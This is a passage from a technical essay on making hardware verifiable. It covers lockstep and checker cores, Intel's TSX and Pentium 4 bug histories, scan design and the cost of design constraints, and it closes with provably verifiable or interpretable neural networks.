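Aviation regulators now accept multicore processors, subject to conditions. EASA published the European guidance, *AMC 20-193*, in 2022, and the FAA published the US guidance, *AC 20-193*, in January 2024. Green Hills Software, which sells software for these systems, calls the two documents substantially identical.

Both assume that each program stays on the core it was assigned at start-up. An applicant who wants to move programs between cores during operation must show that proven limits, such as switching only between approved arrangements, keep the behaviour deterministic. The FAA document also leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several threads at once.

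Applicants also have to deal with interference channels, which are hardware resources through which one program can change another's behaviour or timing. The strictest goal is robust time partitioning, which means that no program uses more than its allotted time, whatever is running on the other cores. Rapita Systems, which sells timing tools, quotes this definition from an earlier regulators' paper.

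Finding all the interference channels is difficult even on a cheap and widely used chip. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) models the four-core processor in the Raspberry Pi 4 as a test case for methods intended for aircraft and cars. It identifies the shared cache, bus and main memory as channels and, less obviously, each core's private cache. On this chip, everything in a private cache must also be in the shared one. If another core evicts a block from the shared cache, the private copy is removed too, so a core can lose data from a cache that no other core can use.

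Khelassi and colleagues propose several ways to reduce interference, including an operating-system setting that stops tasks that interfere badly with each other from running at the same time. To find the code most vulnerable to interference, they trained a machine-learning model to predict how much a program slows down when others compete for memory. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 72% after they trained it to focus on accesses to the shared cache. In tests on matrix multiplication, the predictions never fell below the measured slowdown. This is useful for deciding which code to improve, but tests on one kind of calculation cannot guarantee a bound for other programs.

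## Checking at run time with lockstep and checker cores

Correctness proofs and timing bounds cannot prevent random hardware faults, so many safety-critical chips also check their results while they run. The usual method is lockstep, which compares the outputs of two identical cores.

Lockstep does not replace verification, because redundant units with the same design error will "simply agree to take the wrong action", as Austin observes in *DIVA*. He and others have therefore designed run-time checks that can also catch design bugs. If these checks worked well enough, a company could sell a fast, complicated core without proving it correct, as long as it had proved a small checker correct.

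### Two cores in lockstep

Texas Instruments (2020) describes the lockstep mode of one of its automotive processors, the DRA821U:

1. Core 0 runs the program. The hardware copies every input to core 0, holds the copy for two cycles and then feeds it to core 1.
2. Core 1 does the same work two cycles later.
3. The hardware holds each of core 0's outputs for two cycles and compares it with core 1's.
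4. If the outputs differ, the hardware raises an interrupt.

The delay protects against disturbances that hit both cores at once, such as a failure of the clock or power supply. Suppose the voltage dips at cycle 100. Core 0 is on step 100 and core 1 is on step 98, so their errors fall in different steps and the comparison will normally show a difference. Without the delay, both cores might make the same mistake on the same step. Texas Instruments also places the two cores in separate areas of the chip.

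In lockstep mode, core 1 of the DRA821U receives the data that core 0 reads instead of using its own memories, so a corrupted bit in core 0's memory would reach both cores and cause no mismatch. Memories therefore need their own protection, usually an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair a flipped bit. Electronic Design's *Lockstep Microcontroller For Industrial Applications* reports that Texas Instruments' Hercules chips have a copy of the error-correction logic in each core.

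The comparator can fail too. If it always reported a match, the chip would lose its protection without anyone noticing. One design from Texas Instruments has two comparators, so one can keep working while the other tests itself.

Liao, Ainsworth and colleagues say in *ParaVerser* that lockstep doubles power and area, which halves the computing performance a designer can get from a given budget. The increase for a whole chip is smaller if the designer duplicates only the core and the two cores share the same memories.

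Lockstep detects any fault that makes one core's outputs differ from the other's. The share of faults that a check detects is called its coverage. Engineers can estimate coverage by fault injection, flipping bits in a simulation or a real chip and counting how many the check catches. Coverage matters commercially because the car-safety standard ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for it. At the standard's strictest level, ASIL D, at most about 1% of failures in safety-related hardware should be able to defeat a safety goal directly. Lockstep can still miss a fault in a circuit that the current program does not use, so chips also run self-tests.

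### After a mismatch

The comparator can detect that two cores disagree but not which one is right, so the system usually has to reset the chip or switch to a safe state. By then, the wrong output may already have left the core. In *RM57 CCM Question*, a thread on Texas Instruments' support forum, a user named Dmitri asked whether an erroneous command could reach a peripheral before the chip signalled the error, and the company's engineers replied that it could.

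The comparison takes two cycles, and the error signal takes a few more to reach its pin. A write takes roughly 10 to 20 cycles to reach an output, so the engineers thought the error signal would probably arrive first. On a pessimistic estimate, it would arrive about 10 cycles after the write, or 30 nanoseconds at 330 MHz. These were informal guesses, but the safety manual lists an error reporting time of under a microsecond.

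A microsecond is very short compared with the 10 milliseconds a side airbag has to react. A motor would hardly move during a 30-nanosecond pulse, but a fast digital circuit might respond to it. The designer therefore has to decide whether the system can tolerate a brief wrong output. Blocking all outputs whenever the error pin is active may not work, because the chip's self-tests also trigger that pin on purpose.

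An aircraft cannot switch off its flight controls after a mismatch. One remedy is to run three cores and add a voter, a circuit that passes on any output that at least two cores agree on. If each core fails independently with probability p, the chance that two or more fail is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, that is about three in a million. The formula does not apply to design bugs, because all three cores share them. Austin says the three-core arrangement needs three times the hardware plus the voting logic. After outvoting a core, the system also has to repair that core's state or continue with the other two.

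### Dissimilar processors

Designers can protect against a shared bug by using different processors for the same job. The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers, each with three processing channels. One channel uses an Intel 80486, another a Motorola 68040 and the third an AMD 29050. A different compiler translates the flight-control program for each processor. A bug like the one in the Pentium's divider would therefore affect only one channel in each computer.

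Different processors take different amounts of time to run a program, so a circuit cannot compare their outputs cycle by cycle. The 777's computers instead exchange their calculated commands and select the middle value. If two computers command a control surface to move 4.0 and 4.1 degrees and a faulty third commands 30, they select 4.1.

The 777 uses nine processors for work that one could do, and its engineers had to qualify three types of processor and three compilers. The processors can still share mistakes, because they all run the same source program. If that program or its requirements are wrong, all nine will carry out the wrong instructions.

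### What lockstep requires of a core

Lockstep requires a design in which both cores, given the same inputs, always produce the same outputs after the same number of cycles. If a register holds a random value at power-up and the program reads it before writing to it, the cores can diverge even though neither is faulty. A cache that replaced blocks at random would need to make the same choices in both cores.

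The way the cores start also matters. On one family of chips, Texas Instruments (2022) specifies that the cores should come out of reset two cycles apart, to match the delay between them. Comparison of the cores' interfaces begins only with the first valid transaction.

This requirement is much weaker than the predictable timing that worst-case analysis needs. Even if an analysis tool cannot predict how long a load will take, two cores in lockstep still produce matching outputs, because both receive the data after the same delay. Branch prediction and register renaming need not cause mismatches either, because two identical predictors with the same history make the same predictions.

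Lockstep can therefore work with large out-of-order cores. In 2018 Arm announced the Cortex-A76AE, an out-of-order core for cars. Its split-lock feature lets a pair of cores run in either of two modes. In lock mode, both cores run the same program and act as one checked core. In split mode, they run different programs, which roughly doubles the work they can do but removes the check. The later Cortex-A78AE also has split-lock, and NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for driver assistance and automated driving, has twelve A78AE cores.

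In *MEEK*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues say that lockstep has proved impractical for out-of-order cores that handle several instructions per cycle, because it uses too much energy and chip area and produces too much heat. Arm's products show that companies can build and sell such cores with lockstep, so the objection is to these overheads. A carmaker may accept them for steering or braking, but Liao and colleagues consider lockstep unrealistic for data centres.

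Split-lock protects a carmaker against random hardware faults without requiring a simpler core, but it does not make an out-of-order core any easier to prove correct.

### A simple checker for a complex core

In 1999 Austin proposed DIVA, in which a small checker core tests the results of a complex core. The checker sits after the reorder buffer, just before the results become permanent. For each instruction, the complex core sends the checker the operands and the result.

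The checker then repeats the calculation and, in parallel, rereads the operands from the permanent registers or memory. Suppose register X1 holds 7, one instruction sets it to 2 + 3, and the next adds 4 to it. A renaming bug gives the second instruction the old value, so the core calculates 7 + 4 = 11. The addition is correct, so repeating it doesn't reveal the error, but rereading X1 gives 5 instead of 7. The checker corrects the operand and the result, clears the core's pipeline and restarts it at the next instruction.

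The checker can keep up with a much more complicated core because it receives all these values in advance. When one addition depends on another, an ordinary pipeline needs the first result before it can do the second addition. The checker can test both at once using the core's unverified values, and separately check that the second instruction's operand matches the first one's result. It needs no renaming, branch prediction or reordering.

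Identical cores in lockstep share any bug in their circuits, but a checker can also use slower, simpler arithmetic circuits, which are less likely to have the same bug as the core's fast ones. A checker with a plain division circuit could have corrected the Pentium's wrong division results. Austin cites an estimate that replacing the faulty processors cost Intel $475 million.

DIVA also handles a core that stops making progress. In Austin's design, a watchdog timer expires if no instruction finishes within 60 cycles. The checker then completes the next instruction itself and restarts the core. If the core never recovers, the checker can run the whole program, though very slowly.

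Austin simulated a core that could start four instructions per cycle, running nine standard benchmark programs. The first two rows below compare this core with one that has no checker. The other rows show the further slowdown relative to the first row.

| Version or condition | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Checker shares the core's connections to registers and cache | 3% |
| Checker has one extra connection to the cache | 0.1% |
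| Checker takes four times as long | 0.8% |
| Checker has to correct an error every 1,000 cycles | 2.6% |

The worst slowdown with shared connections was 14%, on a program that already kept the core very busy. The third row suggests that designers could build the checker from large, slow transistors, which resist radiation better, with little loss of speed.

The scheme depends on the checker being correct, since nothing else checks it. Austin expected its correctness to be easy to prove because it resembles a simple in-order core with few dependencies between instructions, but he had not yet done the proof. He had not built the circuit either, so its area and power were unknown. His simulations covered only ordinary program code, not the operating system.

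Austin also assumed that error-correcting codes protected the registers and memory, and that the core passed on the fetched instructions correctly. These assumptions are harder to satisfy when several cores share memory. If a bug in the coherence protocol leaves an outdated value in a cache, the core and the checker both read it and agree, so DIVA still requires a proof that the coherence protocol is correct. Austin also did not address the order in which one core's memory accesses become visible to others.

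### Cheaper checks for physical faults

DIVA's checker is small compared with an out-of-order core, but beside a simple in-order core it would be nearly a second core. Meixner, Bauer and Sorin (2007), in *Argus*, therefore divided the work of a simple core into four tasks that hardware can check separately:

- following the right path through the program (control flow);
- sending each value to the right instruction (dataflow);
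- calculating correctly (computation);
- reading and writing the right memory locations (memory access).

They proved that any error must show up as a mistake in at least one of these tasks. Wagner (2008) explains in *An Effective Verification Solution for Modern Microprocessors* that a compiler first records information about the program's flow. As the program runs, checkers throughout the core calculate signatures, short summaries of what the core is doing, and the hardware compares these with the compiler's information.

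On a prototype of Argus with a four-stage in-order pipeline, Meixner and colleagues measured an average slowdown of less than 4%. Argus increased the core's area by less than 17%, far less than adding a second core would. Their experiments tested detection of transient and permanent errors, so they don't show how many design bugs Argus would catch. Liao and colleagues object that Argus requires changes throughout the core and that its checking hardware can't be used for anything else.

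Data centre operators now have a strong reason to want cheaper checks, because Meta and Google have reported processors that give wrong results without crashing or showing any other sign of a fault. Operators look for these processors with test programs. FleetScanner takes servers out of service to test them and finds 93% of permanent faults within six months. Ripple runs small tests alongside normal work and finds 70% over a shorter period. Until a test finds the fault, the processor can keep corrupting data.

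ParaVerser uses a server's spare cores as checkers. A fast core runs the program, records every load and store, and occasionally copies its registers. Slower cores start from these copies and rerun the program in segments, using the recorded loads. If each segment's stores match the recorded ones and its final registers match the next copy, the whole run is correct by induction. Several slow cores can keep up with a fast one by checking different segments at once.

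Full checking slowed programs by about 1% to 4%, depending on which cores did the checking. The extra energy ranged from 95% in the fastest arrangement to 29% in the slowest. Another mode, which checks only when cores are free, covered 94% to 99% of instructions with a 1% slowdown.

Jiang and colleagues built a similar system at the register-transfer level, using the open out-of-order core BOOM as the fast core and Rocket cores as checkers. They found that earlier simulations had ignored congestion in the connections between cores. They also found the usual proposal of twelve small checkers infeasible, because each Rocket core was a significant fraction of BOOM's size. Their version detects errors within microseconds, whereas safety standards often allow milliseconds.

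BOOM and Rocket are different designs, so checking one against the other could in principle expose a design bug that only one of them has. But both projects aim to find faulty hardware, and both let results take effect before checking them. ParaVerser relies on data-centre software to recover from the errors it detects.

### Falling back to a verified slow mode

Wagner, who did his doctorate under Valeria Bertacco, examined the bugs that manufacturers had reported in processors already on sale and found that most were in the control logic. For example, a particular copying instruction could make some Opteron processors skip the next instruction. The 486 missed a memory-protection violation if an urgent interrupt arrived in the same cycle.

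Manufacturers can fix some bugs with software or microcode, the internal instructions that tell a processor how to carry out complex operations. These fixes can slow programs down. One compiler's workaround for the Pentium division bug could double a program's running time on a faulty chip and increase it by up to 10% even on a good one. Such fixes also work poorly for bugs that aren't tied to a particular instruction, like the one in the 486.

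Wagner's first proposal, field-repairable control logic, lets the manufacturer describe a bug by the state in which it occurs:

1. Engineers investigate a reported bug and write patterns of control signals that identify the dangerous states.
2. The manufacturer sends out these patterns as a patch of about 2 kilobytes or less, which the computer loads at start-up.
3. A small circuit, the state matcher, compares the processor's control signals with the patterns on every cycle.
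4. When it finds a match, the processor discards its unfinished instructions and switches to a slow mode.
5. The slow mode runs one instruction at a time until the danger has passed, and then the processor returns to full speed.

Engineers can formally verify the slow mode before manufacture because, as in Sullerey's restricted pipeline, no instruction depends on another that is still in progress. The processor still runs in its fast mode for ordinary use.

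If the matcher lacks room for every pattern, software can merge similar ones. For example, 101xx1 covers four states, since each x can be 0 or 1, and 1001x1 covers another two. Merging them gives 10xxx1, which covers eight. If the two extra states are harmless, the processor will switch to the slow mode unnecessarily when it reaches them. This only slows it down, and even a very bad patch would just leave it permanently slow.

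This method still requires someone to discover the bug first, which was Lungu's complaint about patches in general. Wagner's second proposal, the semantic guardian, removes that requirement. It treats every control state that the team did not verify before manufacture as potentially dangerous and switches to the slow mode whenever the processor enters one, so the team can ship the chip with part of its state space unverified.

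Wagner says that this slows the processor very little because it rarely enters unverified states in normal operation, even if there are many of them. The slowdown depends heavily on how often it enters them. If each visit to the slow mode wasted 20 cycles, one visit every 10,000 cycles would add 0.2% to the running time, but one every 100 would add 20%. A program unlike those the team used for testing might visit unverified states more often.

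The guardian can protect only against bugs that depend on the control signals it monitors, and in Wagner's patching experiments it monitored only several tens of signals. It cannot detect a wrong product from a multiplier in a verified state. DIVA checks each result, so it can detect that error and needs no record of which states the team has verified.

### Why lockstep sold and design-bug checkers did not

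Lockstep is a standard feature of microcontrollers for cars and industrial equipment, and IBM used a related method in its G4 mainframe processor, which duplicated the core and compared every result before making it permanent. No commercial processor seems to use DIVA or a semantic guardian to protect against design bugs, despite plenty of research on checkers. *A survey of checker architectures* (Kalayappan and Sarangi, 2013) is 34 pages long, and Austin's *Building Buggy Chips* listed two demonstration systems that his group had in mind.

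Safety standards probably explain part of the difference. ISO 26262 calls for numerical evidence about random hardware faults, and lockstep provides it. Texas Instruments could therefore market its Hercules chips for power steering and stability control as suitable for ASIL D. The standard addresses design bugs mainly by regulating how companies develop and verify their products, and a chip company that added a DIVA checker would still have to meet those requirements.

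Lockstep is also easier to add, because the designer can copy an existing core and connect a comparator without understanding much of what happens inside. DIVA changes how a core makes its results permanent, and Liao and colleagues argue that DIVA's error-correcting codes would require invasive changes and affect the paths that limit the chip's speed. With split-lock, customers who do not need the check can use the second core for other work, but a DIVA checker has no other use while the main core is working.

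Manufacturers also had a cheaper way to handle design bugs, because Intel and AMD can already send out microcode updates. These slow a processor down only if someone finds a bug that needs one, whereas a checker takes up area and power in every chip from the start. To justify a checker, a company would have to save money by verifying the main core less thoroughly. Austin argued that it could, but acknowledged that nobody could measure the saving accurately without building a real checker.

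## Weighing the cost and keeping the constraint in force

A company deciding whether to include a single feature has a similar problem, because it must estimate the chance that a bug will escape and cannot test that estimate in advance.

### The decision for one feature

A feature is worth including if G is greater than V + pL. Here G is the money the company expects to earn from the feature's extra performance, V is the extra cost of verifying the design with the feature, p is the added chance that an expensive bug will reach customers, and L is the cost if one does. The break-even value of p is therefore (G − V) / L.

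Here is an example with invented numbers. A feature makes a processor slightly faster, so the company can charge $2 more for each of 10 million chips, and G is $20 million. Verifying it takes 20 engineers a year at $250,000 each, so V is $5 million. A recall would cost $500 million, close to the estimated cost of the Pentium division bug.

| Added chance of a recall | Expected loss | Net value of the feature |
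|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $1.5 million | $13.5 million |
| 1% | $5 million | $10 million |
| 3% | $15 million | Nothing |
| 10% | $50 million | −$35 million |

In this example, the decision depends on the estimate of p. The company can simulate the gain in speed and make a reasonable guess at the engineering time. If verification cost twice as much as planned, the break-even chance would fall from 3% to 2%, and if G were also a quarter smaller, it would fall to 1%. But nobody can count the bugs that verification missed, so two sensible engineers could put p at 0.3% and 10%, which are on opposite sides of all three break-even figures.

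The company can also lower L, for example by making it possible to switch the feature off with a microcode update. A bug might then cost it the $20 million gain and another $10 million in support and compensation, so L would be $30 million and the break-even chance would rise to 50%. The company could therefore accept a much higher chance of a bug, as long as someone finds the bug before it does serious damage.

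The performance loss from a constraint can also be smaller than it first appears. Fractal++ recovered nearly all the speed that earlier provable coherence protocols had lost, and DeNovo did not slow programs down in its tests.

### Scan design, a constraint that lasted

Scan design restricts how engineers build a chip's storage elements, to help them find physical defects in newly made chips rather than design bugs. The number of states makes this testing difficult too. In *LSI/VLSI Design for Testability Analysis and General Approach*, Lam (1982) considers a chip with 40 inputs and 140 storage elements. Testing it exhaustively could take 2^180 patterns, or more than 10^39 years at ten million patterns a second.

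Manufacturers therefore test for particular defects. To find a broken connection, the tester has to put the chip into a state in which the break changes some value, and then get that value to an output pin. In normal operation, either step might take a very long sequence of inputs. Scan design provides a shortcut by linking the storage elements into a chain:

1. In test mode, the tester shifts a chosen state into the chain, one bit per clock tick.
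2. The chip returns to normal mode for one tick, and its logic computes the next state.
3. The tester shifts that state out and compares it with the expected one, while shifting in the next pattern.

This shortens the test because the tester only has to deal with the logic between the storage elements, as if the chip had no memory. Lam says a 10,000-gate chip could contain as many as 300,000 defects. If each needed its own test pattern and the chip had 140 storage elements, the test would take about 42 million ticks, or just over four seconds at 10 MHz. The test could still miss defects that nobody had listed, or combinations of defects that hide each other.

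UMBC's lecture slides *Design for Testability and Scan* trace scan to a 1973 proposal by Williams and Angell. IBM developed a stricter form called level-sensitive scan design (LSSD), which two of its engineers, Eichelberger and a different Williams, presented at a design automation conference in *A logic design structure for LSI testability* (1977). Under the LSSD rules in Abraham's *Design for Testability* (2020), every internal storage element must be a particular kind of latch that brief false signals cannot upset. Each latch must belong to a scan chain, and the clocks that control the latches must never overlap.

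These rules prohibit some useful design techniques. Agrawal and Bushnell (2001), in *VLSI Test*, require that the chip's input pins control every clock and that no clock feeds the data input of a storage element. Instead of using logic to block a register's clock, a designer has to leave the clock running and use the logic to choose what the register stores.

Scan adds a modest amount of area. Course notes in Rohini College of Engineering and Technology's *VLSI Design* give an overhead of 6.7% for a chip with 100,000 logic gates and 2,000 storage elements. That is consistent with adding four gates per storage element and counting each element as ten gates. The figure is calculated for a simpler kind of scan, not measured on LSSD, and it excludes wiring. Scan also adds two gate delays to each path between storage elements, which can slow the clock. IBM also worked on reducing the overhead.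 A patent by Eichelberger and Williams (1978), *Reduced overhead for clock testing in a level system scan design*, describes a way to make the clock networks testable with little extra circuitry.

Scan and built-in self-test are now the most widely used structured methods of making chips testable, according to UMBC. Much of the reason is probably that a manufacturer has to test every chip it makes, so scan saves money on each one, whereas a constraint that makes a proof easier saves money mainly during design. The alternative, adding test connections wherever they seemed useful, did not guarantee good results on large circuits. Scan rules are also easy to enforce, because a program can check them, connect the scan chain and generate the test patterns without any information about what the chip is for.

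### Intel's transactional memory, a feature that failed

Programs with several threads use locks so that only one thread at a time changes shared data. Often the threads would not have interfered with each other, so they wait unnecessarily. In 2013 Intel introduced Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), which let the processor determine as the program runs whether the threads need to take turns (Yoo, Hughes and colleagues, 2013, *Performance Evaluation of Intel® Transactional Synchronization Extensions for High-Performance Computing*).

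With TSX, a thread starts a transaction and works on the data without waiting. If another core writes to something the thread has read, the processor aborts the transaction and undoes its writes. Otherwise all the writes take effect together. The processor therefore has to detect conflicts between cores, hold back writes and preserve the order of memory accesses at the same time. A proof that TSX works would have to cover the caches and much of the core.

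Intel's own documents record a series of problems:

| Date | What Intel did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Disabled TSX on Xeon E3-1200 v3 chips, except for software development | Unpredictable behaviour under complex timing conditions |
| October 2018 | Disabled one of TSX's two interfaces and restricted the other on several later chips | Memory-ordering errors |
| November 2019 | Gave customers the option of disabling TSX on certain chips | A leak of data when a transaction aborted |
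| 2021 | Disabled TSX by default on many 6th- to 10th-generation chips | Memory-ordering errors, at least for the first group of chips |

The first entry comes from Intel's (2020) specification update, which lists the known bugs in those processors. AnandTech's *Intel Disables TSX Instructions* reported that the problem affected every processor of that generation then on the market, and some that Intel had not yet released.

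The 2019 problem resembled the Spectre attacks. While an abort was pending, an unfinished load could pick up data left in the core's internal buffers, and later instructions could leave traces of that data for an attacker to measure. Intel (2019) offered the remedies of clearing the buffers at certain points or turning TSX off.

A white paper from Intel (2021) describes the 2018 and 2021 changes. Its table of chips affected by the 2021 change includes the first Xeon Scalable and Xeon D processors, but its text and Intel's support article on the same change both leave them out. According to the support article, a second update in 2021 extended the change to more chips.

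Intel could disable TSX without breaking programs because it had required any program that uses transactions to include a non-transactional fallback, usually an ordinary lock. The fallback was needed anyway, since a transaction can abort for many reasons. With TSX disabled, every transaction aborts and the program always uses the fallback. It may run more slowly, but it still gives the right answers. Intel didn't need to recall any chips in 2014, although customers who had bought them for TSX lost the benefit.

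### What caused the Pentium 4's bugs

If complexity causes most design bugs, simplifying a processor should prevent most of them. The Pentium 4 provides some evidence, because Intel analysed how its bugs had arisen. Bentley, in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*, reports that engineers recorded 7,855 logic bugs before they sent the design to be manufactured. A statistical study of the causes produced these main categories:

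| Cause | Share of bugs analysed |
|---|---|
| Careless mistakes, such as typing errors | 12.7% |
| Miscommunication between teams or designers | 11.4% |
| Problems in the definition of the processor's organisation | 9.3% |
| Changes to logic or microcode that had overlooked effects | 9.3% |
| Special cases implemented wrongly | 8.0% |
| Powering down parts of the chip | 5.7% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 4.4% |
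| Complexity | 3.9% |
| Registers not properly set at start-up | 3.4% |
| Features defined late | 2.8% |
| Wrong checks written into the design | 2.8% |
| Designer misunderstood what to build | 2.6% |

Complexity was the specific cause of only 3.9% of the bugs. Bentley says it undoubtedly also caused some of the bugs attributed to miscommunication and to the processor's organisation. If it caused all the bugs in those two categories, the total would be 24.6%. Leaving out the power-saving features would have prevented another 5.7%, which would bring the total to about 30%.

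Even that may be too low, because a smaller design has fewer lines in which to make a typing error and fewer special cases to get wrong. The Pentium 4 took more than a million lines of code to describe, which may help explain why Intel found so many more bugs in it than in the Pentium Pro. We can't tell from the categories how many bugs a simpler processor would have had, because they cover only what went wrong in each case. But judging by them, simplification alone probably wouldn't have removed most of the bugs, since poor communication and careless editing also affect simple designs.

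Simplicity also makes it easier for engineers to find the remaining bugs. The Pentium 4 breaks each instruction into smaller operations and reorders them, so testers found it hard to create a particular situation inside the chip by choosing instructions. Bentley compares this to "pushing on a piece of string". His team built separate test environments for the processor's six main parts, and these exposed 3,411 of the 5,809 bugs found by simulation.

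Some bugs were almost impossible to find by simulation. In one rounding mode, the multiplier gave a wrong result for certain pairs of numbers. Random operands would trigger this bug about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts. Intel had simulated about 2.4 × 10^11 clock cycles in total, equivalent to about four minutes on a 1 GHz processor. Even with a random multiplication in every cycle, the chance of triggering the bug would have been about one in two billion.

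Formal verification found the multiplier bug. Intel ran more than 10,000 proofs, focusing on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding because bugs in those areas had reached customers before. The proofs revealed over 100 bugs, and Bentley thought that no other method used before manufacture would have caught about 20 of them. He believed that the multiplier bug, or a similar one in the adder, could have led to another recall like the Pentium's.

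### How constraints erode

A simple design can gradually become complex, and performance targets often start the process. At the clock speeds Intel wanted, the Pentium 4 would have struggled to stay cool enough for an ordinary desktop computer, so the designers added logic that stopped the clock in idle parts of the chip. The final design had about 350 separate conditions for doing so.

Intel's power-saving features saved about 20 watts under typical workloads, but they created new ways for the processor to fail. For instance, one unit could return data late because part of it had been turned off. A team of up to five people worked only on these features and filed more than 200 bugs. Intel probably considered the trade-off worthwhile, and it may have had little choice given the heat limit it faced.

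Late requests do disproportionate damage because engineers have to fit them into logic that already works. Bentley says late features on the Pentium 4 were sometimes rushed and incompletely thought through. Late fixes for speed can also do damage, since moving a calculation to an earlier pipeline stage to meet the target clock speed may break a rule that another block relies on. Timing changes on the Pentium 4 also broke some of the checks engineers had written into the code.

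Reused blocks can introduce features the new project meant to exclude. A block from an older chip may derive priorities from the command type, as in Sullerey's example, even if the new project requires an explicit signal. Rewriting the block takes time and may introduce new bugs, so the team has a good reason to make an exception. Lam's survey of testability, written five years after the IBM paper, already had a section on connecting LSSD circuits to circuits that did not follow the rules.

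Reuse also has advantages. Microcode caused more than 30% of the bugs in the Pentium Pro but less than 14% in the Pentium 4, and Bentley attributes the drop to algorithms carried over from the earlier chip. Intel engineers also reran their Pentium 4 proofs on the first processor derived from it and found a complicated floating-point bug.

### What keeps constraints in force

Certification can make a simple design cheaper to sell. Under the NRC's guidance, a device that an applicant can test completely needs less analysis, so the applicant faces more work as soon as it adds a feature that makes complete testing impossible. ISO 26262 gives a carmaker's supplier less reason to keep a design simple, because the supplier can use a complicated core if it follows the required development process.

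Buyers can write a constraint into a contract, but to avoid a dispute like the one over VIPER, they also need to agree with the supplier on what will count as evidence. They could require a finished proof, its assumptions and the files needed to rerun it, so that they can check the proof themselves.

Automatic checks work earlier, while the team can still change the design. Intel required the Pentium 4 to behave identically in every clock cycle whether its power-saving logic was on or off. Engineers ran the same tests both ways and compared the results cycle by cycle, so they could catch a change that broke the rule soon after someone made it. They also monitored each of the 350 conditions, because fixes for other problems could undo the power savings. The power-saving logic worked fully on the first chips.

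Switches let a company reimpose a constraint after manufacture. Intel has used them for features other than TSX, including the loop stream detector, a circuit that saves work when a program repeats a short loop. In July 2017, Intel announced in a technical advisory that a microcode update would turn off the detector on certain Xeon processors because of a bug that could cause unpredictable behaviour (Intel, 2017). Intel expected no loss of function and at most a minor effect on performance or power.

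Designers have to plan for such a switch before manufacture, and the chip has to work correctly with the feature off. Users can also undo the constraint if the manufacturer leaves them a way. Intel's 2021 update for TSX included a setting that turned transactions back on for software development, though Intel warned that they might still have memory-ordering errors.

### Whether better tools make constraints unnecessary

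If proof tools keep improving, a company that gives up performance today may be avoiding a problem that software will soon solve. The tools have improved since Bentley considered a formal proof of the whole Pentium 4 far beyond the state of the art. Arm later used automatic checks on out-of-order cores, and QED removed the limit on program length from one part of the memory-ordering problem.

AI has started to help with work that used to need specialists, such as finding helper statements for a proof. In Su and colleagues' method, a model checker tests every statement a language model proposes, so a bad suggestion can waste time but cannot make a false proof succeed. However, the two small RISC-V cores they checked are much simpler than a commercial out-of-order processor, and the result does not cover a multicore memory system.

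Some of the strongest proofs also depend on restricting the designer. In *Specification and verification of sequential machines in rule-based hardware languages*, Bourgeat (2023) used the proof assistant Coq to verify a family of pipelined processors, independently of the memory attached to them. His designs consist of rules that each make one complete change to the stored state. The hardware can carry out several rules in one clock cycle, but the result must be the same as if they had run one at a time.

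Bourgeat says that several strict restrictions on the language let him avoid difficulties that had hampered earlier specifications and proofs. He could also prove a processor's front end and back end correct separately. The theorem guarantees that the processor never produces a wrong result, but not that it keeps running, so a processor that froze would still satisfy it.

Better tools can make a feature more or less worth including, depending on which designs they can handle. In the example at the start of this section, the feature was worth $15 million after the cost of verification. Suppose the chance of an expensive bug is 4% with the feature and 3% without it. The feature then adds $5 million in expected losses, which is less than it is worth, so the company should include it.

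Now suppose a new tool can complete a proof of the simpler design but not of the one with the feature, and the proof cuts the simpler design's chance of an expensive bug to 0.1%. Leaving the feature out now avoids $19.5 million in expected losses, so the company should drop it, even though it was worth including before. If the tool later improves enough to prove both designs, and the chance of an expensive bug becomes 0.2% with the feature and 0.1% without it, the feature adds only $0.5 million in expected losses and is worth including again.

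## Building neural networks that can be proved correct or read

Some AI researchers make an argument about neural networks that closely resembles Lungu and Sorin's argument about processors:

1. The cost of checking a model depends on how its developers built it.
2. Some kinds of model are far cheaper to check than others.
3. The performance lost by using them is tolerable.
4. Developers should therefore use them wherever a mistake could do serious harm.

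Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made this case for fields such as criminal justice and healthcare. Other researchers were building methods to explain the decisions of black boxes, models too complicated for a person to follow. She argued that these explanations would prolong bad practice, and that developers should design models people can understand directly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box and criticizes most machine learning users for never trying to build anything else.

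Later advocates have asked for proof as well as readability. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable advanced AI. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that an AI system should come with a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification.

### Learned computations and missing specifications

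A chip designer can leave out a feature that makes proof hard, but a neural network is not built from a list of features. Its developer chooses the architecture, the training data and the quantity that training should minimise. Training then sets the network's parameters, which are mostly weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part affects another. The developer can forbid certain weights or penalise networks that are hard to check, but has to train the network to find out what it will compute under those constraints.

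Most of what people want from AI also lacks a complete specification. Arm could generate its specifications from the processor manual, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Researchers therefore usually prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that the network classifies one image correctly and that no small change to the pixels will alter the answer. A limit of 8/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The proof does not cover a new photograph of the same object.

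Language is even harder. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built partly from questions that people ask to find out whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The researchers generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning, drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all their numbers, and asked whether the network classified every point in that box correctly.

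The winning tool settled all 1,080 cases. It proved 418 and found a counterexample in the other 662, although the training had aimed to make the networks robust inside such boxes. A proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A counterexample may be less serious than it looks, because it can be a point in the box that no real sentence produces.

Specifications are easier to write when the inputs are a few physical quantities. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that compute turning advice for aircraft to avoid collisions, has only five inputs, and researchers have written ten properties for it. This suggests that the argument applies best to small networks with narrow tasks.

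### Why undecided units make proof hard

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the results and a constant. The most common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero if this sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise.

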